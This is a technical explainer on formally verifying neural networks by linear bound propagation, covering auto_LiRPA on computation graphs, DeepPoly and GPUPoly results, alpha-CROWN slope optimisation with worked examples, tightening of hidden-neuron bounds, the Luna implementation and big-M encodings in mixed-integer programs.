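### From layers to general graphs

Many networks are not a simple chain of layers. In a residual network, for example, a skip connection carries a value around one or more layers and adds it to their output. The auto_LiRPA library handles these cases by treating the network as a computation graph without cycles, in which each node is one operation and the edges show which results it uses.

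Every node i has a coefficient matrix A_i, and the whole graph shares one constant d. Throughout the calculation,

(the sum of A_i h_i over all nodes) + d ≤ the output,

where h_i is now the value at node i. At the start, the output node's matrix is the identity and everything else is zero. The algorithm then takes a node, replaces A_i h_i by a linear bound in that node's inputs, adds the new coefficients to those inputs' matrices and sets A_i to zero. When it finishes, only input nodes have non-zero coefficients.

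The algorithm must process the nodes in an order that lets it add all the parts of a value's coefficient before choosing a line. Suppose a value h comes from the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, feeds two later operations, and reaches the output with coefficient 1 along one path and −1 along the other. The parts sum to 0, so h drops out and the result is exact. If the algorithm handled the paths separately with α = 1, it would get the lower bound z − (0.75z + 0.75), which equals −1 at z = −1. That bound is sound but looser than necessary, and the algorithm would also have to process everything before that neuron twice.

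To avoid this, auto_LiRPA first counts how many later operations on the way to the output use each node's value. Each time it processes one of these operations, it lowers the node's count by one, and it adds the node to the queue when the count reaches zero. Xu and colleagues prove by induction that the algorithm processes every non-input node exactly once, after all the nodes that depend on it. The output has no successors, so the algorithm processes it first. If the algorithm processes each of a node's successors exactly once, the node's count reaches zero exactly once, so the algorithm also processes that node once.

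Constants need similar care where paths split and rejoin, because a constant sent along every path would be counted more than once. To avoid this, auto_LiRPA adds each contribution once to a single running constant, while the C++ tool in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* passes a node's constant to only the first of its inputs.

A new operation needs only a linear lower and upper bound in terms of its inputs. Multiplication is a useful example, because Transformers multiply computed values together. If x ≥ l_x and y ≥ l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0, and expanding the product gives

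xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

The other three combinations of endpoints give a second lower bound and two upper bounds.

Xu and colleagues tested IBP, forward mode, and forward mode followed by a backward pass from the output on a normally trained Transformer that correctly classified the sentiment of 82.0% of test sentences. When an attacker could replace one word, the three methods verified 0.6%, 60.6% and 65.0% of the sentences, respectively. With up to six replacements, the two linear methods verified 35.0% and 38.7%. On a normally trained LSTM, an older kind of language network, neither linear method verified any sentences, so a method that supports an architecture may still not give useful bounds on it.

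### The DeepPoly experiments

Singh and colleagues evaluated DeepPoly in 2019 on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. They counted only images that the network classified correctly. They compared DeepPoly with Fast-Lin, DeepZ and AI2. AI2 is an earlier zonotope analyser whose rules are not tailored to ReLUs.

DeepPoly, DeepZ, Fast-Lin and AI2 were all run on a six-layer MNIST network with 610 hidden neurons, with ε from 0.005 to 0.03. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most properties. DeepZ and Fast-Lin proved equally many, as expected, because they bound ReLU with the same lines. AI2 was much slower and less precise. The remaining comparisons were between DeepPoly and DeepZ, and the table gives a selection.

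| Network | Hidden neurons | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,810 | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 4,106 | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid | 3,010 | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh | 3,010 | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 7,178 | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 53% | 70% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% |
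| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly's advantage was clearest on fully connected networks, where it was also up to seven times faster than DeepZ. The convolutional networks in the table were trained with DiffAI, an early form of certified training. On these networks, DeepPoly's advantage was smaller, and DeepZ occasionally did better. DeepPoly was also slower on them, taking 331 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 network in the last row, compared with 46 for DeepZ. A convolutional neuron depends on only a few neurons in the layer before, and DeepZ's zonotopes made better use of this sparsity.

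The paper also proved robustness to rotation, the first such proof for rotations that interpolate between pixels. The proof covers one MNIST image of a three, with every pixel changed by up to 0.001 and the image then rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. DeepPoly needs a box of inputs, and a single box around these rotated images also contains many images that are not rotations of a three. The proof failed with one box, however precisely the box was computed.

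They then divided the 110 degrees into 220 ranges of half a degree, with one box for each. Verification still failed when they computed each box in a single step, but it succeeded when they split each half degree into 300 smaller intervals, bounded the pixels on each, and took the smallest box around the results. Computing the boxes took about two and a half minutes, and the 220 DeepPoly runs took five and a half. The proof covers one image on the 610-neuron network, but the same splitting works for any set of inputs that a few hundred boxes can cover tightly.

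### GPUPoly

The computation required for the backward passes soon became the main obstacle to using DeepPoly on larger networks. In 2020, Müller and colleagues introduced GPUPoly, which computes the same bounds on a graphics processor. Graphics processors are well suited to matrix products, but standard library routines ran out of memory on medium-sized convolutional networks because they stored huge matrices that were mostly zeros.

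GPUPoly stores only the coefficients that can be non-zero. A convolutional neuron depends on a small window of the previous layer, and this window grows as the pass moves back toward the input. A window W neurons wide becomes (W − 1)s + f wide one layer back, where f is the filter width and s is the stride, the distance the filter moves between neighbouring outputs. GPUPoly computes the size and position of each window in advance and multiplies only the dense blocks inside it.

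GPUPoly also avoids unnecessary backward passes. It first runs an interval pass, which identifies many stable neurons, and then starts backward passes only for the rest. During these passes, it regularly concretises the partial results and drops any neuron that turns out to be stable.

The table shows median times per image for the original DeepPoly on a 14-core processor and for GPUPoly on an Nvidia V100.

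| Network | Neurons | Training | DeepPoly | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 8.3 s | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 88,000 | normal | 271 s | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 3,010 | normal | 15 s | 8.04 ms |
| MNIST, convolutional | 48,000 | DiffAI | 12 s | 0.54 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,000 | DiffAI | 38 s | 0.73 ms |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 230,000 | DiffAI | 309 s | 4.54 ms |

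These runtimes imply speed-ups of roughly 900- to 1,900-fold on the normally trained networks and 22,000- to 68,000-fold on the DiffAI ones. The paper's text reports a speed-up of at most 250-fold for normal training and does not explain the discrepancy. The speed-ups reflect both better algorithms and very different hardware.

GPUPoly's best-known result is a median of 34.5 milliseconds on a 34-layer residual network with almost a million neurons. This speed depends heavily on how the network was trained. Training with DiffAI leaves few neurons unstable, so most backward passes end early. The median was 16.9 milliseconds on an 18-layer residual network trained with DiffAI, but 397 seconds on the same architecture trained against gradient-based attacks, even with a much smaller ε. The slides for the conference talk, *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, also list networks trained this way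 as a notable exception to the speed-up over DeepPoly.

The fast networks were also much less accurate. The million-neuron network classified 356 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, compared with 823 for the 18-layer network that took 397 seconds. GPUPoly verified 229 of those 356 images at ε = 8/255.

Müller and colleagues also compared GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which bounds the hidden neurons with intervals and runs a backward pass only from the output. CROWN-IBP was much faster on most networks. But on the three normally trained networks it verified none of the 25,352 correctly classified images, while GPUPoly verified 20,695. Without the slower backward passes from hidden neurons, the bounds on networks like these are too loose to be useful.

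## How alpha-CROWN optimises the slopes

Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a valid bound. Alpha-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the highest bound on the property being verified, whereas DeepPoly and CROWN set the slopes by a fixed rule.

Write α for the list of slopes of all the unstable neurons. For fixed α, the backward pass returns a linear lower bound L(x, α) on F(x), and alpha-CROWN looks for the slopes that make its minimum over x as large as possible:

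max over α of (min over x of L(x, α)), with every slope between 0 and 1.

The inner minimum has an exact formula, so only the outer maximum needs a search. Every α tried gives a sound lower bound, so the search can stop after any number of steps and return the highest bound found, though a poor search leaves that bound looser.

### A worked example

Take the network

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 2.

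This is the absolute value of x, so its true minimum is 0. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* uses the same identity to turn the average absolute error of an image decoder into a quantity that ReLU rules can bound.

The first neuron's pre-activation ranges from −1 to 2 and the second's from −2 to 1, so both are unstable. Both outputs have coefficient 1, so the lower bound uses both lower lines:

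f(x) ≥ α₁x + α₂(−x) = (α₁ − α₂)x.

If α₁ is larger than α₂, the lowest point is at x = −1 and the bound is −(α₁ − α₂). If α₂ is larger, the lowest point is at x = 2 and the bound is 2(α₁ − α₂). If the slopes are equal, x cancels and the bound is 0.

| Choice of slopes | α₁, α₂ | Total area of the two relaxations | Lower bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly, CROWN | 1, 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Fast-Lin | 2/3, 1/3 | 4 | −1/3 |
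| Equal slopes | ½, ½ | 4.5 | 0 |

Here the smallest area gives the worst bound and the largest area gives the best one. DeepPoly picks the smallest region for each neuron separately, but both of its lower lines are too low at x = −1. The first gives −1 instead of the true output of 0, and the second gives 0 instead of 1. Equal slopes give a looser region for each neuron, but their errors cancel when the network adds the outputs.

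Setting every slope to 0 would also give the exact answer here, but no single setting is best for every property. For example, the lower bound on max(0, x) − cx over the same interval, where c is a constant between 0 and 1, is (α − c)x, so only α = c gives the exact minimum, 0. The best slope for the same neuron is therefore 0 for the property max(0, x), 1 for max(0, x) − x, and ½ for max(0, x) − ½x. In the last case, α = 1 gives −½ and α = 0 gives −1, so trying only these two endpoints would miss the exact minimum.

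### Following the gradient

Alpha-CROWN uses the gradient of the bound to decide which way to move each slope, because a network can have thousands of unstable neurons, too many to optimise by hand. In a network with one hidden layer, if a neuron's coefficient is positive, the derivative of the bound with respect to its slope is that coefficient times the neuron's pre-activation at the worst-case input, the x where L is lowest. If the coefficient is negative, the lower bound uses the upper line, so the slope has no effect.

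In the example, DeepPoly's slopes (1, 0) make x = −1 the worst case. The pre-activations there are −1 and 1, so the gradient is (−1, 1): lowering α₁ and raising α₂ both improve the bound. With a step size of 0.25, the search goes

- from (1, 0), with bound −1,
- to (0.75, 0.25), with bound −0.5,
- to (0.5, 0.5), with bound 0.

One more step in the same direction, to (0.25, 0.75), would overshoot. The worst case would move to x = 2, and the bound would fall back to −1. An implementation should therefore keep the best bound it has found, and shrinking the step size during the search also helps.

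The full algorithm, which is a form of projected gradient ascent, works as follows:

1. Run CROWN and record the slope it gives each unstable neuron. These are the starting values.
2. Run a backward bound pass with the current slopes and concretise the result.
3. Compute the gradient of that number with respect to every slope.
4. Move the slopes a small step in the direction of the gradient.
5. Replace any slope below 0 by 0 and any slope above 1 by 1.
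6. Return to step 2, keeping the highest bound so far. Stop when the bound is positive, when it no longer improves, or when the step limit runs out.

Step 5 is essential for soundness. A slope of 1.2, for example, would put the "lower" line above the ReLU for every positive z. If the program starts from CROWN's slopes and keeps the best bound it finds, the final bound is never worse than CROWN's.

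Step 3 applies ordinary gradient back-propagation to the bound pass in step 2. Machine learning libraries compute these gradients automatically, so alpha-CROWN is fairly easy to build on top of auto_LiRPA. Xu and colleagues point out that the gradients are harder to get from GPUPoly, which is written directly in GPU code.

Shortly before alpha-CROWN, *Fastened CROWN* (2019) used projected gradient descent to search for bounding lines that tighten the final result.

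### Why the search may miss the best slopes

With one hidden layer and fixed values of l and u, L(x, α) is linear in the slopes for each x. Its minimum over x is therefore concave in the slopes, because a minimum of linear functions is concave. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes approaches the best bound.

A second hidden layer breaks this property. Consider

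f(x) = max(0, max(0, x) − 1), again with x between −1 and 2.

Let α₁ be the slope for the inner neuron and α₂ the slope for the outer one. The backward pass gives f(x) ≥ α₂(α₁x − 1), whose minimum is −α₂(1 + α₁). This bound is 0 at (α₁, α₂) = (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). At the midpoint (½, ½) it is −¾, which is below the average of those two values, −½. A concave function is never below that average at the midpoint, so maximising the bound over the slopes is a non-convex problem.

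The cause is the product α₁α₂. In general, the linear bound contains a product of weight matrices and slope matrices, one pair per layer, so slopes from different layers multiply each other. The slopes of later layers also affect the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient, which determines whether the neuron's lower or upper line is used. The coefficient passes through 0 when its sign changes, so the bound is continuous there, but the bound's gradient can jump. If the hidden neurons' bounds also depend on slopes, the final bound depends on the slopes in a more complicated way.

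Gradient ascent can therefore stop at a local optimum, and Xu and colleagues do not guarantee that it finds the global one. This does not happen in the example above, where raising α₂ always lowers the bound, so every starting point leads to α₂ = 0 and the exact answer. If the hidden neurons' bounds are held fixed, the best possible slopes give the same bound as the LP verifier.

Two implementations of alpha-CROWN can produce different bounds even with the same number of steps and initial step size. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* compared Luna and auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmark sets, using 20 steps and an initial step size of 0.5 for both. On CPUs, Luna's average output ranges were narrower on five sets, equal on four and wider on two. Most differences were below 3%, but Luna's ranges were about 10% narrower on one set of controller networks. For the aircraft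 collision networks, the paper attributes the differences to the two tools reaching different local optima. These differences were largest for properties where competing outputs are close together and the gradient is small.

### Separate slopes for the lower and upper output bounds

An upper bound on the output also depends on the slopes, because computing it uses a neuron's lower line whenever that neuron's coefficient is negative.

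In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's coefficient is the same in both passes, so its slope affects only one of the two output bounds. In deeper networks it can affect both. Suppose an unstable neuron's output h feeds two later neurons with weight 1, and

y = max(0, z₃) − max(0, z₄),

where z₃ and z₄ both range from −1 to 1. Their upper lines have slope ½, and suppose their lower lines have slope 1. For the lower bound on y, the pass uses the lower line for z₃ and the upper line for z₄, so the coefficient of h is 1 − ½ = ½. For the upper bound it is ½ − 1 = −½. Both passes therefore use the lower line of h, but they combine it with different expressions in the other variables. As with max(0, x) − cx, the best slope may then differ.

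Luna keeps two sets of slopes and runs the optimisation twice, once to raise the lower bound and once to reduce the upper bound. According to the paper, sharing one set often makes the bounds less precise. Proving F(x) > 0 needs only a lower bound, so it doesn't require the second run.

A similar conflict can arise between specification rows. Luna maximises the sum of the lower bounds over all rows. If each row has its own slopes, this is the same as optimising each row separately. If the rows share slopes, the sum can rise while one row's bound gets worse. For example, with a shared α, the earlier properties max(0, x) and max(0, x) − x have lower bounds −α and −2(1 − α). Their sum is largest at α = 1, where the second bound is exact but the first falls to −1.

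### Sigmoid, tanh and other smooth functions

With a smooth activation function, each neuron usually has two parameters to optimise, one for each bounding line. An implementation can adjust either the slope of a line or the point where it touches the curve.

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, give a general way to do this. They choose a slope m for the upper line and then shift the line up just far enough to be safe. For an activation function g, the upper line is mz + b, with

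b = max over z between l and u of (g(z) − mz).

The lower line uses the corresponding minimum. Every slope now gives a valid line, so gradient steps cannot make the bound unsound. The maximum occurs at l, at u, or at a point where the curve has slope m. For tanh, those points are where tanh z = ±√(1 − m), so the program compares at most four values.

Some valid slopes are never useful, because another line is at least as tight everywhere on the interval. For tanh between −1 and 1, the useful slopes of the upper line run from DeepPoly's 0.42 to CROWN's 0.82. An optimiser can choose any slope in this range, depending on how the later layers use the neuron's output.

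Useful slopes for ReLU range from 0 to 1, but for a smooth activation function the useful range differs from neuron to neuron and can be very narrow. For one function and interval in the paper, it runs from 0.057 to 0.125. When Kern and colleagues let the slopes leave the useful range, the first gradient step made the bounds much worse. They fixed this by computing the range for each neuron and writing the slope as a smooth function of an unrestricted parameter, which keeps the slope within the range at every step.

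GELU and Swish, two smooth activation functions similar to ReLU and common in language models, have no simple formula for the points where the curve has a given slope. Kern and colleagues therefore enclose the function once between two piecewise linear functions and shift the linear bound against those, which avoids a slow soundness check at every step. Their code for the activation functions that both tools support has 154 lines, compared with 1,340 in alpha-CROWN.

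*Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) also develops adjustable lines for the sigmoid, whereas much of the earlier work used fixed ones. A simpler case is the parametric ReLU, which returns az instead of 0 when z is negative. If a is between 0 and 1, the lower line can have any slope from a to 1, and the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### What the optimisation gains and costs

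The clearest measurements compare optimised and fixed slopes without branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison for eight MNIST networks, using the first 100 test images. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack found no violation, an upper limit on how many any sound verifier can verify. The DeepPoly figures come from an earlier publication.

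| Network | ε | DeepPoly | CROWN | Optimised lines | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 63 | 81 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 49 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 0.014 | 30 | 65 | 84 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 18 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 24 | 72 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 44 | 58 | 96 |
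| Tanh, convolutional | 0.005 | 16 | 55 | 69 | 98 |

Of the two fixed rules, CROWN does better on six networks and DeepPoly on two, but the optimised lines beat both on all eight. The gain over CROWN ranges from 9 to 48 images. Part of this gain arises because the optimisation also tightens the bounds on hidden neurons.

The benefit of optimising the lines depends on the activation function. Shi and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10 images that plain CROWN could not verify and an attack could not break. The optimised lines verified 27% to 44% of these images on GELU networks, but only 2% to 4% on networks that use the sine function.

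These gains take a lot of computation, because T steps need T full sets of backward bound passes and a gradient computation at each step. Kern and colleagues timed alpha-CROWN on two MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons, using four processor cores and 20 steps for each of the lower and upper output bounds. On the sigmoid network, optimisation raised the number of verified images from 27 to 33 out of 100 and the total time from 16 seconds to 3,185. On the tanh network, the count rose from 10 to 20 and the time from 19 seconds to 3,579. Graphics processors reduce these times considerably, and Xu and colleagues estimate that the optimisation is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

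Choosing better starting lines can help more than optimising poor ones. On a convolutional MNIST network with GELU activations, optimisation raised the number of images alpha-CROWN verified from 64 to 70, but Kern and colleagues verified 72 with their lines before optimisation and 75 after it. The gap was much larger for Mish, another smooth relative of ReLU. Alpha-CROWN breaks Mish into a long chain of simpler operations and bounds each separately, and it verified only 6 images even after optimisation. Bounding Mish directly verified 63 before optimisation and 66 after it.

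Optimising the slopes can also fail to certify any more queries. In the experiments with the wireless image decoder, DeepPoly and alpha-CROWN certified the same 211 of 700 queries. Alpha-CROWN certified all 211 in its first pass, before changing any slopes. The decoder had been trained in a way that limits how strongly its output reacts to its input, and DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough for these queries.

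The original alpha-CROWN paper instead measures the gain by how quickly a complete verifier finishes. Xu and colleagues allow 100 gradient steps for the first bound and 10 for each later case in branch and bound, with early stopping. In an appendix, they separate the effect of optimising the slopes from that of processing many cases at once on a graphics processor. Their baseline is BaBSR, an earlier verifier that bounds each case with a linear program.

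With fixed slopes, the verifier ran at only 0.89 to 0.96 times the speed of BaBSR even when it processed many cases at once, because the bounds were too loose to settle many cases. With optimised slopes, it was 2.1 to 9.9 times as fast as BaBSR even when it handled one case at a time. When both versions processed many cases at once and differed only in their slopes, optimisation cut the average solving time by a factor of about 5 to 50 across the five problem sets. The true factor is probably larger on the harder sets, because each run had a one-hour limit that many of the fixed-slope runs must have reached.

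## How backward passes tighten the bounds on hidden neurons

Optimising the slopes changes only the lower line of an unstable neuron. Lowering the upper line requires tighter pre-activation bounds l and u, which may also show that the neuron is stable. The tightness of these intermediate bounds often affects the final result more than the slopes do.

### Where l and u come from

DeepPoly and CROWN bound a hidden neuron in the same way as the output. A backward bound pass that starts from the pre-activation z gives l, and one that starts from −z gives −u. Each pass needs lines for the neurons in all earlier layers, so the calculation works forward through the network:

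1. In the first hidden layer, every pre-activation is an affine function of the input, so interval arithmetic gives the exact l and u.
2. These values fix the lines for the first layer.
3. Backward passes from each neuron in the second layer use those lines to find its l and u.
4. The new values fix the second layer's lines, and the process continues until it reaches the output.

Li and colleagues describe the same procedure as a recursion. To bound a node, the algorithm first bounds the inputs of every activation function that the node depends on. The recursion ends at the network's input, whose bounds are given in the verification problem.

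*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes the recursion for alpha-CROWN with a single function per layer. Let φ_k(c) be a lower bound on c · h_k, where h_k holds the outputs of layer k and c is any row of coefficients. If w is one neuron's row of weights in the next layer and b is its bias, then

l = φ_k(w) + b and u = −φ_k(−w) + b.

Once l and u are known for the whole layer, the ReLU lines turn c · h_(k+1) into a linear function of h_k, which φ_k also bounds. Maximising this bound over the layer's slopes gives φ_(k+1)(c). Any looseness in φ_k therefore affects φ_(k+1) twice, through the intervals and through the final bound.

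Tighter l and u can loosen the bounds that CROWN and DeepPoly compute, because the fixed slope rule may switch from α = 0 to α = 1. If u = 0.9, for example, raising l from −1 to −0.8 reduces the lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −0.8. Optimising the slopes avoids this, as long as the search returns to α = 0. The LP verifier never has this problem, because the triangle for the tighter l and u lies inside the old one.

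### An example with a second layer

The absolute-value network from the previous section needs another layer to show the effect of l and u. Let x lie between −1 and 2 as before, and let

z = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),
y = max(0, z + 2) − max(0, z) − 2.

Since z is the absolute value of x, it is never negative, and y = (z + 2) − z − 2 = 0 for every input.

DeepPoly's slopes give z ≥ x, so l = −1. The upper lines give z ≤ ⅓x + 4/3, so u = 2. The neuron that receives z + 2 is then always on, but the one that receives z seems to be unstable, and its upper line is ⅔(z + 1). The backward pass from y starts with

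y ≥ z − ⅔(z + 1) = ⅓z − ⅔.

With DeepPoly's slopes, z can be as low as −1 and the result is y ≥ −1.

Now suppose we optimise the slopes in this last pass but keep l and u fixed. Equal slopes give z ≥ 0, which improves the bound to −⅔. No choice of slopes can do better, because the upper line has height ⅔ at z = 0. The LP verifier also gives −⅔ if it uses the same l and u. In its worst case, z = 0 and the second-layer ReLU outputs ⅔ instead of 0.

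The only way forward is a better l. For any l between −1 and 0, the best possible bound on y is

2l/(2 − l),

which is −⅔ at l = −1, −0.4 at l = −0.5, and exactly 0 at l = 0. When l reaches 0, the neuron is stable, z cancels, and the slopes in the last pass no longer matter. Reaching l = 0 takes the same equal slopes as before, but in the pass that starts at z.

IBP also finds l = 0 here because it adds two outputs that cannot be negative. If the network instead computed the same function as z = 2 max(0, x) − x, with x carried forward by a neuron that is always on, IBP would put z between −2 and 5, while DeepPoly would still give −1 to 2. The table compares three ways of getting the hidden bounds for this second version of the network.

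| Source of l and u | Range of z | Bound on y with DeepPoly's slopes in the last pass | Bound on y with the best slopes in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −2 to 5 | −1.71 | −1.43 |
| Backward pass, fixed slopes | −1 to 2 | −1 | −0.67 |
| Backward pass, optimised slopes | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 |

The last column also gives the bound the LP verifier would return with each range. In this example, moving from one row to the next improves the bound more than optimising the last pass does.

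### Optimising the hidden and output bounds together

Alpha-CROWN can adjust the slopes in every pass at once. In the original version of the example, there are two slopes in the pass from z and two in the pass from y. Write D for the difference between the two slopes in the pass from z, and d for the difference in the pass from y. When neither difference is negative, l = −D and the bound on y is

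−D(2 + d)/(2 + D).

DeepPoly's slopes are (1, 0) in both passes, so D = d = 1 and the bound is −1. At this point, the gradient is (−⅔, ⅔) for the hidden slopes, used in the pass from z, and (−⅓, ⅓) for the output slopes, used in the pass from y, so the bound is twice as sensitive to the hidden slopes. One gradient step of size 0.75 moves the hidden slopes to (½, ½) and the output slopes to (¾, ¼), which makes both D and the bound 0.

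The objective here is only the bound on y, with no separate term for how tight l is. The hidden slopes still receive a gradient because the bound on y depends on the upper line of max(0, z), that line depends on l, and l depends on the hidden slopes.

In the alpha-CROWN paper, Xu and colleagues point out that the method can get tighter bounds than a linear program (LP) because it can keep improving l and u. With l and u fixed, no choice of slopes can give a tighter bound than the LP. But the LP has to keep l and u fixed, because the upper line u(z − l)/(u − l) would no longer be linear if they were variables.

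The comparison is with an LP whose hidden bounds are fixed. In the example, minimising z with one LP would give l = 0, and a second LP would then prove y ≥ 0. Joint optimisation gives some of the same benefit without solving two LPs for every hidden neuron.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this by plotting the bounds on one problem over 200 gradient steps. They first compute l and u with CROWN's fixed slopes and build an LP from these bounds. This LP gives a much better bound than CROWN, but alpha-CROWN overtakes it after a few steps. A new LP built from the optimised l and u gives a slightly better bound than alpha-CROWN. So the slope search had not quite reached the best bound for its own l and u, but the improvement in l and u more than made up for that. Most complete verifiers at the time built their LPs from unoptimised bounds or from plain intervals.

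### How many slopes?

If each hidden neuron has its own slopes for every earlier layer, the total number of slopes is O(L²d²) for L layers of d neurons, according to *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which extends alpha-CROWN for use in branch and bound. By the paper's formula, six hidden layers of 500 unstable neurons would need 7.5 million slopes for the hidden bounds alone.

Wang and colleagues therefore share slopes among the neurons of a layer, which cuts the number of slopes to 15,000 in this example. The original alpha-CROWN used only one slope per unstable neuron for all the hidden bounds and the output bound, or about 3,000 slopes here. Sharing keeps the bounds sound but can make them looser, because the best slope for an earlier neuron may differ between two hidden neurons, just as it may between two specification rows.

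Wang and colleagues also measured how much the hidden bounds affect an LP's results. They used seven networks trained against gradient-based attacks, with 200 test images each, and built the LP separately from each of three sets of hidden bounds. The loosest set came from a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter, which bounds each ReLU with parallel lines as Fast-Lin does. The others came from CROWN and from joint optimisation. The table shows the percentage of images verified for each network. All the networks except the first classify CIFAR-10 images.

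| Network | CROWN | Joint optimisation | LP, Wong–Kolter bounds | LP, CROWN bounds | LP, jointly optimised bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 14.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 14.0 |
| CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 21.5 | 14.5 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| CNN-A-Mix | 23.5 | 25.0 | 19.0 | 24.0 | 25.0 |
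| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 36.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

On the MNIST network, the same LP verifies 0.5%, 3.5% or 14% of the images, depending only on how l and u are computed. Replacing CROWN's bounds with optimised ones helps much less on the CIFAR-10 networks, where it verifies at most two more images out of 200. Joint optimisation matched the LP built from its own hidden bounds on all seven networks. It took 1.6 to 5.5 seconds per image, while the LP took 40 seconds to 24 minutes.

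Joint optimisation doesn't always make a complete verifier faster, because spending more time on each bound leaves less for splitting. In a test on three sets of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues found that it reduced the average solving time from 140 to 118 seconds on one set and from 91 to 78 on another, but increased it from 5.2 to 5.7 seconds on the third.

### Choices an implementation has to make

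The published algorithm does not specify many of these details. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* explains how its C++ implementation of alpha-CROWN handles them.

Luna begins with an IBP pass and then, like GPUPoly, runs backward passes only for neurons that IBP leaves unstable. IBP's bounds on a stable neuron can be looser than CROWN's, although the paper justifies this shortcut by claiming they are already as tight. On the second input box of the max network, for example, every neuron is stable, but IBP's output range is wider than the true one, which a backward pass would find. If that output fed another ReLU, Luna would keep the wider range. This does no harm for a ReLU, because the neuron is on in either case and its line is h = z whatever l and u are. The same shortcut would lose precision with a sigmoid, whose lines always depend on l and u.

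Luna stores its slopes by the node they belong to and the node where the backward pass started, so a ReLU layer can have different slopes for bounding the next layer and for bounding the output. Each gradient step updates all the slopes together, using a loss that contains only the output bounds. One could add a term that rewards tight hidden bounds, but this could conflict with tightening the output bounds, and the balance between the two would need tuning for each network.

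With a loss of this kind, a gradient step can loosen some hidden bounds, which can make stable neurons unstable and loosen the bounds in later layers. Luna prevents this by keeping the best l and u found so far for each neuron. If the best lower bound is −0.5 and the new slopes give −0.8, both are valid, but Luna uses −0.5 in the next pass because it is tighter.

The bound −0.5 does not depend on the current slopes, so ordinary differentiation would give a zero gradient, and the slopes that produced −0.8 would stop updating. Luna instead computes the gradient as if it had used −0.8, a method called a straight-through estimator. The slopes then keep updating and may later produce a better bound than −0.5.

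The paper lists these choices among the main reasons Luna's output ranges differ from auto_LiRPA's, though it does not test each one separately. With a limit of 300 seconds on CPUs, Luna also finished more problems, 1,974 of 2,004 compared with 1,887 for auto_LiRPA. Most of the difference comes from one set of large image classifiers, where Luna finished 170 of 200 problems and auto_LiRPA finished 100. On a GPU, both tools finished every problem, and Luna was typically two to three times as fast.

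Start-up time explains a good part of this. On networks small enough to analyze almost instantly, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA took about 4.8, mostly to load Python and its libraries. On five of the eleven benchmark sets, Luna's average lead on CPUs was smaller than that difference, so auto_LiRPA probably calculated the bounds faster there. Luna's faster start-up still helps a verifier that calls the tool many times, but the results on the large classifiers are better evidence that Luna computes bounds faster.

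### Hidden bounds in mixed-integer programs

Other solvers need l and u as well. A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, and it can represent a ReLU exactly. For each unstable neuron, the usual encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force h = z when δ = 1 and h = 0 when δ = 0. This is the big-M formulation, and l and u are its big-M constants. Any valid l and u give the right answer, but the running time depends heavily on them.

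An MIP solver starts by letting δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then allow h to be at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line of the triangle. The solver therefore starts from the LP verifier's bound, which is poor when l and u are loose. If the bounds show that a neuron is stable, δ has only one possible value and the solver has one fewer variable to branch on. Whether a solver can handle the formulation depends so much on l and u that *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) trains networks with this in mind.

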